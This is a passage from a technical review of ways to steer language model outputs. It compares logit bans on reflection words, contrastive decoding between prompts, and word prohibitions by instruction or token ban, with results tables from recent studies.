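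Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, effectively banned words such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe" by giving their logits large negative values. In three models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, this shortened answers to competition maths problems by 13% to 31%, while accuracy changed by between about −2 and +6 percentage points. The reduction is far larger than the banned words alone could account for, so most of it must come from text that would have followed them.

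In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of reasoning. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the token that ends it and added "Wait" instead. This amounts to banning one token and boosting another without limit at a single step.

All three papers also report attempts to control length through the text the model reads. The table includes two such methods besides the instructions in *s1*. One states a token budget in the prompt, and the other, NoThink, starts the model's reasoning with a statement that the model has finished thinking. The AIME 2024 competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

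| Model and test | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, AIME 2024 | None | 6,109 | 50.0% |
| | Prompt: think briefly | 8,033 | 30.0% |
| | Prompt: think at length | 9,651 | 36.7% |
| | "Wait" inserted at the end | 7,320 | 56.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | None | 8,979 | 42.0% |
| | Prompt: token budget | 8,734 | 46.7% |
| | Reflection words banned | 5,764 | 42.0% |
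| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, six maths benchmarks | None | 6,105 | 43.9% |
| | NoThink | 4,502 | 41.8% |
| | Reflection words banned | 4,234 | 44.0% |

In these tests, changing the tokens controlled length more reliably than instructions did. The instruction to think briefly made s1-32B think longer on AIME, but shortened its answers to the easier MATH500 problems from 3,298 tokens to 2,537. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a version to follow token limits, but it used about 7,900 tokens with a limit of 1,024 and about 7,500 with a limit of 16,384.

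These were early open reasoning models that followed such instructions poorly. Models trained to adjust their effort on request might do much better, so the table is better evidence about these models than about prompts in general.

The accuracy results also need some caution, because the gain from "Wait" on AIME is two problems in a single run. In a separate comparison, blocking the end of the reasoning twice and adding "Wait" each time solved one more AIME problem and left accuracy on MATH500 unchanged. Blocking the end without adding any word lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 93.0% to 90.2%, which suggests that the word matters and not just the extra length. But a follow-up, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found that adding "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. For most problems the answer hardly changed, and the models often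 repeated what they had already written.

Banning reflection words can also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, lost more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table learned in a similar way but lost nothing on average. One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768. Shorter reasoning helps a model finish within a tight token limit, which can offset the loss of useful checks.

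Research in 2026 has moved towards weaker or more selective penalties. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalised 50 words that signal hesitation in a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at lower precision to save memory. This made reasoning 12% to 23% shorter with no loss of accuracy, while penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) scores each completed reasoning step and applies the full penalty after a high score, half after a middling one and none after a low one, so the model can still reconsider weak steps.

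### The same words, discouraged by a prompt or a ban

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) make the closest comparison of the two controls in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They used the same list of words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", in two conditions. In one, they prompted the model to use formal language and avoid the words. In the other, they used software to ban them.

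The ban removed the words but often not the behaviour. In one answer, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem without using any banned word. On one benchmark, "wait" became more frequent when the model was prompted to avoid it, perhaps partly because the prompt contained the word. Yet on GSM8K, the same kind of prompt stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from checking its reasoning in many answers, whereas the ban left nearly all the reflective answers reflective.

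The prompt changed more than the use of these words. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.0% to 33.1%. When Yu and colleagues replaced the list with unrelated words such as "large" and "left", accuracy was still 32.4%, so most of the gain had little to do with reflection. Banning the reflection words gave 28.5%. They did not test the prompt and the ban together, so we can't tell whether the effects add up.

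### Whether the text returns to what the prompt implies

A single changed token may not matter for long, because the prompt is still there and the model may return to what it would have written anyway. There is good evidence that this happens. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models could recover from distorted openings, and that the loss of quality did not grow with the length of the opening.

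von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this in nine open reasoning models. They took correct solutions, disturbed the reasoning at one of five points and let the same model continue eight times. The disturbances included false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Expressions of doubt increased just after the disturbance but returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

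Recovery made the reasoning longer, however. A Wikipedia passage lengthened the reasoning of QwQ-32B, one of the stronger models, by 167%. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all nine models could solve, which makes recovery look easier than it would be on harder ones. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found that inserting an arithmetic error into the reasoning reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, while larger models lost much less accuracy.

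Changes in style lasted longer than false facts. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased all the reasoning up to a certain point, keeping the content but removing many expressions of doubt, the models continued in the more confident style, and only 7.6% of the later sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in undisturbed reasoning. In seven of the nine models the reasoning became 22% to 62% shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention. The paraphrase changed far more than one token, but the result shows that models don't automatically return to their usual style.

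These results fit the example of the story and the report. Under the stricter prompt, 67% of texts that begin with "Once" still turn out to be reports, so the text usually returns to what the prompt implies. The formula accounts for this, because a token from which the model usually recovers has little influence. A maths problem has one right answer, which gives the model a reason to abandon a false step, whereas a prompt that asks for a story may not specify a setting for the model to return to. Bigelow and colleagues similarly point out that a person who says "hole" when they mean "hotel" would probably not change the story to fit the mistake, but a language model might.

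Sometimes the prompt largely settles the outcome before the model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the classifier could do this before the model had written any reasoning. Changing a word in the reasoning may then have little effect on the decision. Even so, activation steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

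Most experiments on error recovery insert text that the model would be unlikely to write itself. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) notes that this may make errors easier to detect, but models still commonly missed simple ones. A moderate logit bias mostly promotes tokens that were already plausible, so the model is probably less likely to treat them as mistakes.

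A fixed bias also acts at every step, so a model that returns to its usual course after one changed token soon faces the same bias again. Von Recum and colleagues tested repeated disturbances by inserting up to five wrong steps and letting the model reason in between. Most models got worse only gradually, and the two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy. But these were separate errors, each of which the model could correct. The bans on reflection words are the closest test of a constant bias. Under those bans, the models checked their work in other ways, but their answers stayed shorter.

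## Using a second prompt to compute the logit adjustment

A ban on "wait" removes the word everywhere, including places where it would have opened a useful check. A context-dependent adjustment could avoid this, but a developer can't write one by hand for every text the model might produce. A second prompt provides a way to compute it. At each step, the software runs the model on the main prompt and on an altered version of it, then adds a multiple of the difference to the logits. This technique is contrastive decoding between prompts. (The name comes from an earlier method that contrasts a large model with a small one.)

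If z_main and z_second are the two sets of logits, the software samples from

softmax(z_main + α · (z_main − z_second)).

The two prompts determine the direction of the adjustment, and the contrast strength α sets its size. At α = 0, the second prompt has no effect.

### One step with three tokens

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model with instructions to play a six-year-old. When a user asks for the melting point of iron, it answers "It's 1,538 degrees Celsius". Suppose the answer can begin with only three tokens, and the second prompt is the usual "You are a helpful assistant". (The probabilities under the two prompts are invented.)

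| First token | Child prompt | Default prompt | Difference in log-probability | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 60% | 65% | −0.08 | 23.2% | 4.5% |
| "Um" | 30% | 5% | 1.79 | 75.4% | 95.4% |
| "Iron" | 10% | 30% | −1.10 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Log-probabilities can replace logits here because the two differ by the same constant for every token, which softmax cancels. "Um" becomes the most likely token even though it is not the most likely under either prompt. The contrast favours tokens that are more likely under the child prompt than under the default prompt, however likely they are to begin with.

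The software then appends the chosen token to both texts and repeats the process. If the model has just written "1,538 degrees Cel", it predicts the same ending under both prompts, so the adjustment is close to zero, whereas a fixed bias on "Um" would still apply. The difference between the two runs should also shrink as the text grows, because both contain the same output. After several childlike sentences, another is likely even under the default prompt.

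Contrastive decoding multiplies a prompt's effect on log-odds by 1 + α, whereas a fixed bias adds to it. For example, the child prompt raises the log-ratio of "Um" to "It" by 1.87 compared with the default prompt, so the total increase at α = 1 is 3.74. If a developer rewords the main prompt and keeps the second one, every change that the rewording makes to a log-ratio also doubles at α = 1.

### From images to text

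The arithmetic comes from image generators, where it is called classifier-free guidance. The generator makes one prediction with the user's description and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applies this to language models without further training. The paper's guidance strength equals 1 + α, so a strength of 1 means no contrast. The strengths below are values of α.

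The second prompt can omit the main prompt's text, or it can be a negative prompt, which represents what the developer wants to move away from. In one test, Sanchez and colleagues used a chatbot's default system prompt as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one that asks for a sad response, as the main prompt. At a strength of α = 2, people judged that the answer generated with the contrast followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. It was about as relevant to the user's question as the answer generated without the contrast, but relevance declined at strengths of 3 and above. The 611 votes cover six strengths, so each figure is based on only about 100 votes.

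The contrast had to be much weaker to help with programming. A model with 350 million parameters solved 11.0% of the HumanEval tasks on the first attempt without a contrast, 11.8% at α = 0.1 and 8.6% at α = 1. With 100 attempts per task, every strength made the results worse, and the share solved fell from 22.0% without a contrast to 17.6% at α = 1. The contrast concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so repeated attempts are more alike.

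Later methods mostly changed what the two prompts contain. PreAdD (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) measures the effect of a prefix placed before the prompt and scales it in either direction. A developer can write a prefix that encourages toxic text, then use a negative multiplier to steer the output away from toxicity. Context Steering (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) scales the influence of background information, such as details about the user, to control how personalized an answer is. Xia's correction for stereotypes, described earlier, also subtracts the effect of an added passage.

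### Strengthening a system prompt

Dong and colleagues contrasted a custom system prompt with a default one in five open models on five benchmarks. The table shows percentage scores on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, under its strict scoring rule.

| Model | No contrast | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
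| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

All five models improved at α = 1, but at α = 2 four did worse than without a contrast. The paper's text reports an average gain of 5.2 points and a smallest gain of 2.0, but its table shows 3.1 and 1.1.

More than half of the total gain comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how reliably models follow system prompts and also found a gain for this model, of 8.5 points at α = 1 on their own version of IFEval. The Llama result therefore seems solid, but it may not be typical of other models.

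The gain also depends heavily on the wording of the system prompt. Dong and colleagues tested five wordings of the same constraints with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The score rose by 1.2 points with the wording used in the table, and from about 57% to 68.6% with another. Although the contrast magnifies each wording's effect on the logits, in this experiment it reduced the gap between the best and worst wordings from 7 points to 3.6, mainly by raising the scores of the weaker ones.

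A second benchmark, OffTopicEval, tests whether a model with a narrow role, such as a medical assistant, refuses questions outside that role. Some of these questions are written to trick the model into answering. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with two choices of second prompt. One is the default system prompt, and the other describes an overly helpful assistant that answers everything.

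| Second prompt | Accepts legitimate questions | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default, α = 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default, α = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Overly helpful, α = 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

Using the default prompt as the second prompt made the model refuse more questions of every kind. The paper's text describes acceptance of legitimate questions as stable or even rising, but in the main results it fell on all five models. Acceptance held up only when the second prompt described the unwanted behaviour. A plausible reason is that a medical assistant is generally readier to refuse than a general one, whereas the overly helpful prompt still mentions the assistant's role and differs mainly in whether the model keeps to it.

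However, the more specific second prompt was worse for disguised questions. With it, four of the five models refused fewer of these questions at α = 3 than with no contrast, although Dong and colleagues present such questions as a particular strength of the method.

The largest changes came when the system prompt called for behaviour that training discourages. When told to play a weak student, Qwen2.5 14B still answered 91% of maths questions correctly. This fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. But at α = 2 the model also got worse at playing a strong student, with accuracy falling from 92.5% to 75.5%. Contrasts also brought the reading level of texts closer to the age in the prompt. For the 14B model, the average error fell from 3.4 school grades to 2.1 at α = 1 and 1.8 at α = 2.

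### Separate contrasts for an instruction and a passage

A prompt often has several parts, and contrasting it with a single second prompt may strengthen the wrong part. This matters when a model has to answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Context-aware decoding (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the full prompt with the question alone. This removes the passage but also changes the instruction, because "answer using the passage" no longer makes sense.

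Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, separated the two with two second prompts:

1. The first keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge.
2. The second keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with one from another question.

Lee and colleagues first measured the effects of replacing the passage and replacing the instruction, using 200 questions from NQ-Swap, a dataset in which the passage gives an altered answer. For example, one passage states that Paige O'Hara plays Captain Phasma in *Star Wars*, when the actress is Gwendoline Christie. They had six models answer from the full prompt, then checked how far each replacement lowered the log-probability of the tokens the models had written. In the median model, replacing the passage had 22 times as large an effect as replacing the instruction.

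That figure covers every token, including ones that follow almost automatically from the previous words. For the choice between the passage's answer and the memorised one, the passage mattered 7.3 times as much. The instruction alone still moved the log-odds between the two answers by 1.4 to 8.4, which multiplies the odds by between 4 and about 4,400.

The instruction mattered mainly when the passage conflicted with the model's memory. With the original, accurate passages, the instruction's median effect was 59% smaller, while the passage's was 31% smaller. Strengthening the instruction should therefore do less harm when the passage and the model's memory agree.

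#### Whether the two effects add up

Replacing both parts lowered the log-probability by only 0.77 times the sum of the separate reductions. Lee and colleagues explain that an instruction to ignore the passage has little left to change once the passage is irrelevant. But the joint reduction would then be about equal to the reduction from replacing the passage alone, and it was smaller in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and dataset. The instruction to ignore the passage must have offset part of the reduction caused by the irrelevant passage. Perhaps a model that has to use an irrelevant passage responds that it found no answer, while a model free to ignore the passage gives some answer.

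The two prompt changes interact clearly on the first scale, but their effects nearly add up when measured as log-odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one. In all six models, the joint effect on these log-odds was between 91% and 102% of the sum of the separate effects. These percentages are approximate because they compare medians over questions.

#### Results with two strengths

The method, factorized contrastive decoding, adds both differences to the log-probabilities ℓ of the full prompt:

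ℓ + 1.0 · (ℓ − ℓ_instruction) + 0.5 · (ℓ − ℓ_passage).

Here ℓ_instruction and ℓ_passage are the log-probabilities under the two second prompts. Lee and colleagues chose the strengths using separate development questions and used the same two strengths for all models. The table shows averages over the six models. The scores measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions and word overlap with the correct answer on the others. The last column gives, for ordinary passages, the share of correct answers that each method made wrong.

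| Method | Part changed in the second prompt | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | None | 60.3 | 74.7 | – |
| Context-aware decoding | Both together | 68.1 | 72.6 | 7.1% |
| Random-passage contrast | Passage | 66.1 | 74.4 | 5.0% |
| Instructive Decoding | Instruction | 66.0 | 74.7 | 5.3% |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | Each separately | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.7% |

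Before rounding, the factorized method gains 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. Context-aware decoding did slightly better on the counterfactual passages but turned nearly twice as many correct answers wrong elsewhere. For example, when a user asked Llama 3.1 8B in which year the US hockey team won the Olympics, it gave the correct answer from the passage, 1960, without context-aware decoding, but answered "not provided" with it.

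The gain on ordinary passages comes entirely from Mistral 7B, whose score rose by 7 points. Mistral tends to answer in full sentences, and every contrast shortened its answers, which raises a score based on word overlap. The average for the other five models fell from 76.9 to 76.5, compared with 74.3 under context-aware decoding. In a separate test on the larger Qwen3 32B, the factorized method raised the score on counterfactual passages from 62.2 to 70.3 but lowered it on ordinary ones from 82.3 to 80.1. Separate contrasts avoid most of the damage to answers on ordinary passages, but they don't generally improve them.

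In another test, the choice of second prompt affected how often models followed an instruction. Lee and colleagues asked models to write a famous quotation with a different last word from the real one. Without a contrast, 66.0% of answers ended as requested. Contrasting with a prompt that had no instruction raised this to 69.1%, and contrasting with one that requested some other ending raised it to 72.0%. The second prompt probably works best when it differs from the main one only in the detail the developer wants to strengthen.

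#### A stricter instruction together with the contrasts

Lee and colleagues also tested two prompts, each with and without a logit adjustment. The standard prompt tells the model to use the passage, and the stricter one tells it to do so even if the passage contradicts what it learned in training. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test in which the passage supports a false option.

| Test and method | Standard instruction | Strict instruction |
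|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, no contrast | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| NQ-Swap, both contrasts | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| FaithEval, no contrast | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| FaithEval, both contrasts | 70.0 | 72.1 |

The interaction is −1.5 points on NQ-Swap and +0.9 on FaithEval, so the gains from the prompt and the adjustment are nearly additive. The interaction was larger in the experiment with five wordings of a system prompt, at about 10 points between the contrast and the two most different wordings. Both experiments combine a prompt with an adjustment that the software recomputes from that prompt, so neither can show how a fixed bias would behave. Lee and colleagues tested only short answers.

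### Why large strengths fail

A contrast responds to ratios of probabilities, and these can be enormous for tokens that are very unlikely under both prompts. The hockey question illustrates this. Suppose the model gives "1960" a probability of 95% with or without the passage, because it already knows the answer. Suppose the token "not", as in "not provided", has a probability of 1% with the passage and 0.01% without it, since nobody would write "not provided" when there is no passage to consult. (These figures are invented.)

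At α = 1, each token's weight is the square of its probability with the passage, divided by its probability without the passage. This gives "1960" a weight of 0.95 and "not" a weight of 1, so "not" overtakes the right answer despite having only a 1% chance. At α = 2, the weight of "not" rises to 100, while "1960" stays at 0.95.

The usual remedy is a plausibility threshold. Mu and colleagues banned every token whose probability was less than a tenth of the most likely token's. In the example, the cutoff is 9.5%, which rules out "not". The threshold has to apply to the probabilities before the contrast. After the contrast, "not" is among the most likely tokens, so an ordinary filter that keeps the most likely tokens would keep it.

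Mu and colleagues found that the threshold brought only modest gains. However, they varied it on a version of Llama that they had already trained to follow system prompts, and that version hardly benefited from contrasts anyway. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how much a threshold helps when the contrast is strong.

A threshold also can't prevent every error. In the six-year-old example, all three tokens are plausible under the child prompt, yet at α = 2 the contrast makes "Um" almost certain. If the same thing happens at every step, the text becomes a caricature. Lee and colleagues tested Instructive Decoding at strengths up to 8 on their development questions. The average gain peaked at 3.1 points at strength 2, but at strength 8 the method did 10.9 points worse than ordinary sampling.

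The other problem concerns the text as a whole. One natural goal is to sample each complete text y in proportion to

P_main(y)^(1+α) / P_second(y)^α,

which favours texts that are much more typical of the main prompt than of the second. In their derivation, Sanchez and colleagues treat contrasts at each step as equivalent to this. They are not, for the same reason that a low temperature differs from sharpening whole texts: softmax normalises the probabilities separately at every step.

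Suppose a text can open with A or B, which are equally likely under both prompts. After A, both prompts give the same next-token probabilities. After B, one token has a probability of 90% and another 10% under the main prompt, and the reverse under the second prompt. At α = 1, the normalising factor is 1 after A and 0.9²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9 = 8.1 after B. The formula for whole texts therefore makes B 8.1 times as likely as A, whereas applying the contrast at each step leaves them equally likely. The stepwise contrast strengthens the main prompt's influence where the two prompts' predictions differ, but it doesn't steer the text towards openings that would give that prompt more influence later. Raising α doesn't correct this, because it only exaggerates the differences at each step.

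### Contrasting brief and verbose prompts

The most unusual version takes the contrast from a different model. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, wanted to shorten the written reasoning of Qwen3 32B. They had a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, read the large model's reasoning under two prompts. One asks for the fewest possible steps and no repeated checks, and the other asks for extreme thoroughness. At each step, the software adds

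5 · (z_brief − z_verbose)

to the large model's logits. The large model reads neither prompt. Several safeguards limit the small model's influence. The software only considers tokens within the top 95% of the large model's own probability, doesn't adjust the token that ends the reasoning, and switches the contrast off for the final answer.

On seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, this shortened the reasoning by 31%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which Luo and Chen count as unchanged. They also tested a fixed ban on "wait", "but" and similar words, which shortened the reasoning by 20% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The difference in accuracy was largest on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the ban lowered accuracy by 14.4 points and the contrast did not lower it.

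The contrast did better because its effect depends on what the model has already written. In correct solutions to AIME problems, the small model's two sets of predictions differed seven times as much after the correct answer first appeared as before it. While the model is still working towards an answer, both prompts lead to similar predictions. After that, the small model predicts another check when given the verbose prompt and an end when given the brief one. Most of the text that the contrast removed came after the answer. "Wait" remained at least as common per thousand tokens, so the model still checked its work, but fewer times.

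Two further tests indicate that the direction of the adjustment matters, not just its size. When Luo and Chen assigned the same adjustments to randomly chosen plausible tokens, the reasoning length changed by only 1%. When they reversed the sign, the reasoning on AIME 2025 became 26% longer.

Giving the brief instruction directly to the large model, Qwen3 32B, worked nearly as well as the contrast on several benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the instruction shortened the reasoning by 28% and the contrast by 29%. Other models followed the instruction less closely. On two maths benchmarks, it shortened EXAONE 4.0's reasoning by 8% and Granite 4.2's by 14%, while contrasts from small models of the same families achieved 25% and 40%. A contrast is therefore most useful when an instruction changes a model's output in the right direction but not far enough.

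Accuracy also falls at high strengths with this method. Doubling the strength to 10 on AIME 2025 shortened the reasoning by 36% but lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, even though the software still excluded implausible tokens.

### An amplified prompt or a third kind of control

Contrastive decoding changes the logits, but it uses prompts to compute the change. We could see it as a way of amplifying a prompt or as a third kind of control alongside prompts and fixed biases.

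The argument that the method amplifies the prompt's existing effect is that it has no other source of information. If the main prompt and the second prompt lead to the same predictions, the adjustment is zero at any strength. A contrast can make a model act more like a six-year-old only if the prompt already moves it in that direction. Mu and colleagues similarly suggest that contrasts may amplify a model's existing mechanisms for following system prompts. Their results are consistent with this. Before their additional training, a contrast raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on their version of IFEval from 66.6% to as much as 77.2%. After the training, the model scored 84.0% without a contrast and at most 85.1% with one, perhaps because little of the prompt's effect remained to be amplified.

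Amplification with a second prompt does more than make the model more certain. If the second prompt made all tokens equally likely, a contrast would only multiply the main prompt's logits by 1 + α, which is the same as lowering the temperature. Lee and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.3 raised their overall average by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the two contrasts.

Contrasting two prompts is arguably a third kind of control, because it offers choices that a single prompt does not. Lee and colleagues could give the instruction twice the strength of the passage. Dong and colleagues kept the same main prompt but switched to the overly helpful second prompt and raised the strength from 1 to 3. Llama then rejected 4% of legitimate questions, down from over a quarter, while refusing about as many undisguised off-topic ones. In DoubtLess, the large model has no brief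 or verbose prompt to amplify, so describing the adjustment as amplifying a prompt fits only the small model.

A contrast also may not match the effect of any prompt somebody could write. Golowich and colleagues found that the logits under one prompt are approximately a weighted sum of the logits under others, and a contrast is such a sum, with weights of 1 + α and −α. But their finding doesn't imply that every weighted sum corresponds to a real prompt. At high strengths the contrast probably doesn't, which would help explain why the text deteriorates.

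The basic method, with one model and one second prompt, seems better described as amplifying a prompt than as a separate kind of control. This description predicts that a contrast does nothing where the prompt has no effect and that it exaggerates the prompt's side effects, such as refusing legitimate questions. With several second prompts or a second model, the developer controls more than how strongly a prompt applies, so it makes sense to treat the method as a separate kind of control.

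It also has drawbacks that a better prompt does not. The software needs access to the logits at every step, so the method is mostly limited to open-weight models. A contrast within one model roughly doubles the computation, and the version with two extra prompts took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. The strength also needs tuning for each task and often for each model. When Luo and Chen replaced their 0.6-billion-parameter helper with a 1.7-billion-parameter one and kept the strength at 5, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 72% to 50%.

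## Forbidding words by instruction, by logit ban, or by both

A developer who wants to keep a word out of a model's output can forbid it in the prompt, ban its tokens, or do both. An instruction usually makes the word less likely but can't rule it out. A ban blocks particular tokens completely, but the model may still build the word from other tokens, misspell it or use a synonym.

### How often an instruction fails

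Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, follows instructions not to use a word. Each of the 2,500 prompts asked for exactly one English word and had one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana tested each prompt both without restriction and with an added sentence that forbade the obvious answer by name. The model answered each restricted prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

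The instruction failed more often when the word was more likely to begin with.

| Word's probability without the instruction | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary writing. A model that can write a whole sentence can avoid the word "Paris" by writing "the city on the Seine", which it can't do in a one-word answer.

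The averages also obscure a large difference between successes and failures. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's greedy answer still contained the forbidden word. Among the prompts in the last row, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points in the successes but only 19 in the failures. The average probability of the word's first token fell from 93% to 22% in the successes and from 94% to 86% in the failures.

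In log-odds, these averages correspond to biases of about −3.9 and −0.9. The same sentence acted like a strong bias under some prompts and a weak one under others. A fixed bias of −3.9 would have lowered the probability to about a quarter in both groups. Part of the gap exists by definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word stays likely.

The instruction made the forbidden word more likely on about 410 of the 2,500 prompts (27% of the failures and 13% of the successes). It failed on 41% of these prompts, compared with 22% of the others. When the word's initial probability was below 20%, the instruction failed on only 62 of 1,004 prompts, but on those 62 it raised the word's probability by 41 percentage points on average.

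Rana traced the difference between successes and failures to the last six of the model's 28 layers. Replacing the activations in late layers with those from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by up to 38 percentage points in the successes and lowered it by up to 15 in the failures. Doing the same in early layers had no effect. The instruction therefore seems to act through the late layers, whether it suppresses the word or promotes it.

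These results all come from one fairly small model, and larger or newer models may behave differently. Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the paper's first version, so figures quoted from that version may differ from those given here.

### Whether naming a word brings it to mind

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes how mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a language model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it. In Rana's data, an instruction forbidding a word raised that word's probability in only 16% of prompts.

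Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a rebound in most of the nine open models they tested. They wrote "Do not mention" and a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. But their main results compare the probability after short and long stretches of text, rather than with and without the instruction. A word is generally more likely soon after it has appeared, so this comparison doesn't show that the instruction backfired. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, had not been trained to follow instructions. One of the newest, gpt-oss-20b, showed little rebound or even the reverse.

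In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond to requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", with and without an instruction not to mention white bears. The model mentioned them in 10% of the texts it wrote without the instruction and in none of those it wrote with it. However, they also say they excluded texts that broke the rule from their analyses, so the zero may partly reflect that filter.

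Texts written under the instruction were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without the instruction, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. The difference was the same when the instruction described the concept ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions") instead of naming it. Rana suggests that developers avoid naming the forbidden word, but did not test this. Ramnauth and Scassellati's result suggests that describing the concept may bring it to mind just as much as naming it.

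Telling a model to avoid a word can have a much larger effect on a text's theme. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a secret word that they must not mention or hint at, then asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but it often influenced what they were about. With the secret word "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When a model read two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, five of the seven models chose correctly 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

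Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. When asked to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. The word still influenced the text, but in the opposite direction, so the guesser now tended to pick the other story and its accuracy on Opus's stories fell from 78% to 25%.

Calling a word a secret probably draws more attention to it than an ordinary style rule would. The 420 comparisons per model are all the ways of pairing just 15 stories, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Still, the experiment shows that a model can avoid a forbidden word as instructed while the word shapes the whole text. A logit ban that the prompt doesn't mention can't have this effect, since the model never reads the word.

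### What a token ban misses and what it catches by mistake

Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, written about six months after GPT-3 became available, is an early account of bans in practice. Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3 and let players ban words from their stories.

In one example, GPT-3 gave " Paris" a probability of 41% when asked for the capital of France. With a bias of −1, " Paris" was still the most likely token. With a bias of −10, the model wrote " paris" in lower case, which GPT-3 builds from the tokens " par" and "is". When the developers also suppressed " par", both spellings were blocked and the answer became "France is a country".

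For AI Dungeon, Latitude searched the model's vocabulary for every form of a banned word. "Suddenly", which some players disliked because it often came just before their character died, has three single-token forms that differ in capitals and spacing. Latitude gave each form a bias of −100. If a word had no token of its own, Latitude made its first token less likely, and acknowledged that this could also block harmless words.

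*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. A developer can instead ban "atonic" only when it follows "cat", as vLLM's bad_words setting does, but by then the model has written "cat" and has to continue from there. Even if the developer bans every usual form of a word, the model may still be able to write it, because most vocabularies contain single letters and other short pieces that can spell almost any word.

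The problem is most visible when the ban covers a letter. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral 7B Instruct, a small and now old model, on writing short texts without a certain vowel. All 25 prompts named the forbidden letter, so every ban was combined with an instruction. Human raters scored each text from 1 to 5 for quality and from 1 to 3 for how well it kept to the spirit of the rule. Any text that contained the letter automatically got a 1 for the rule.

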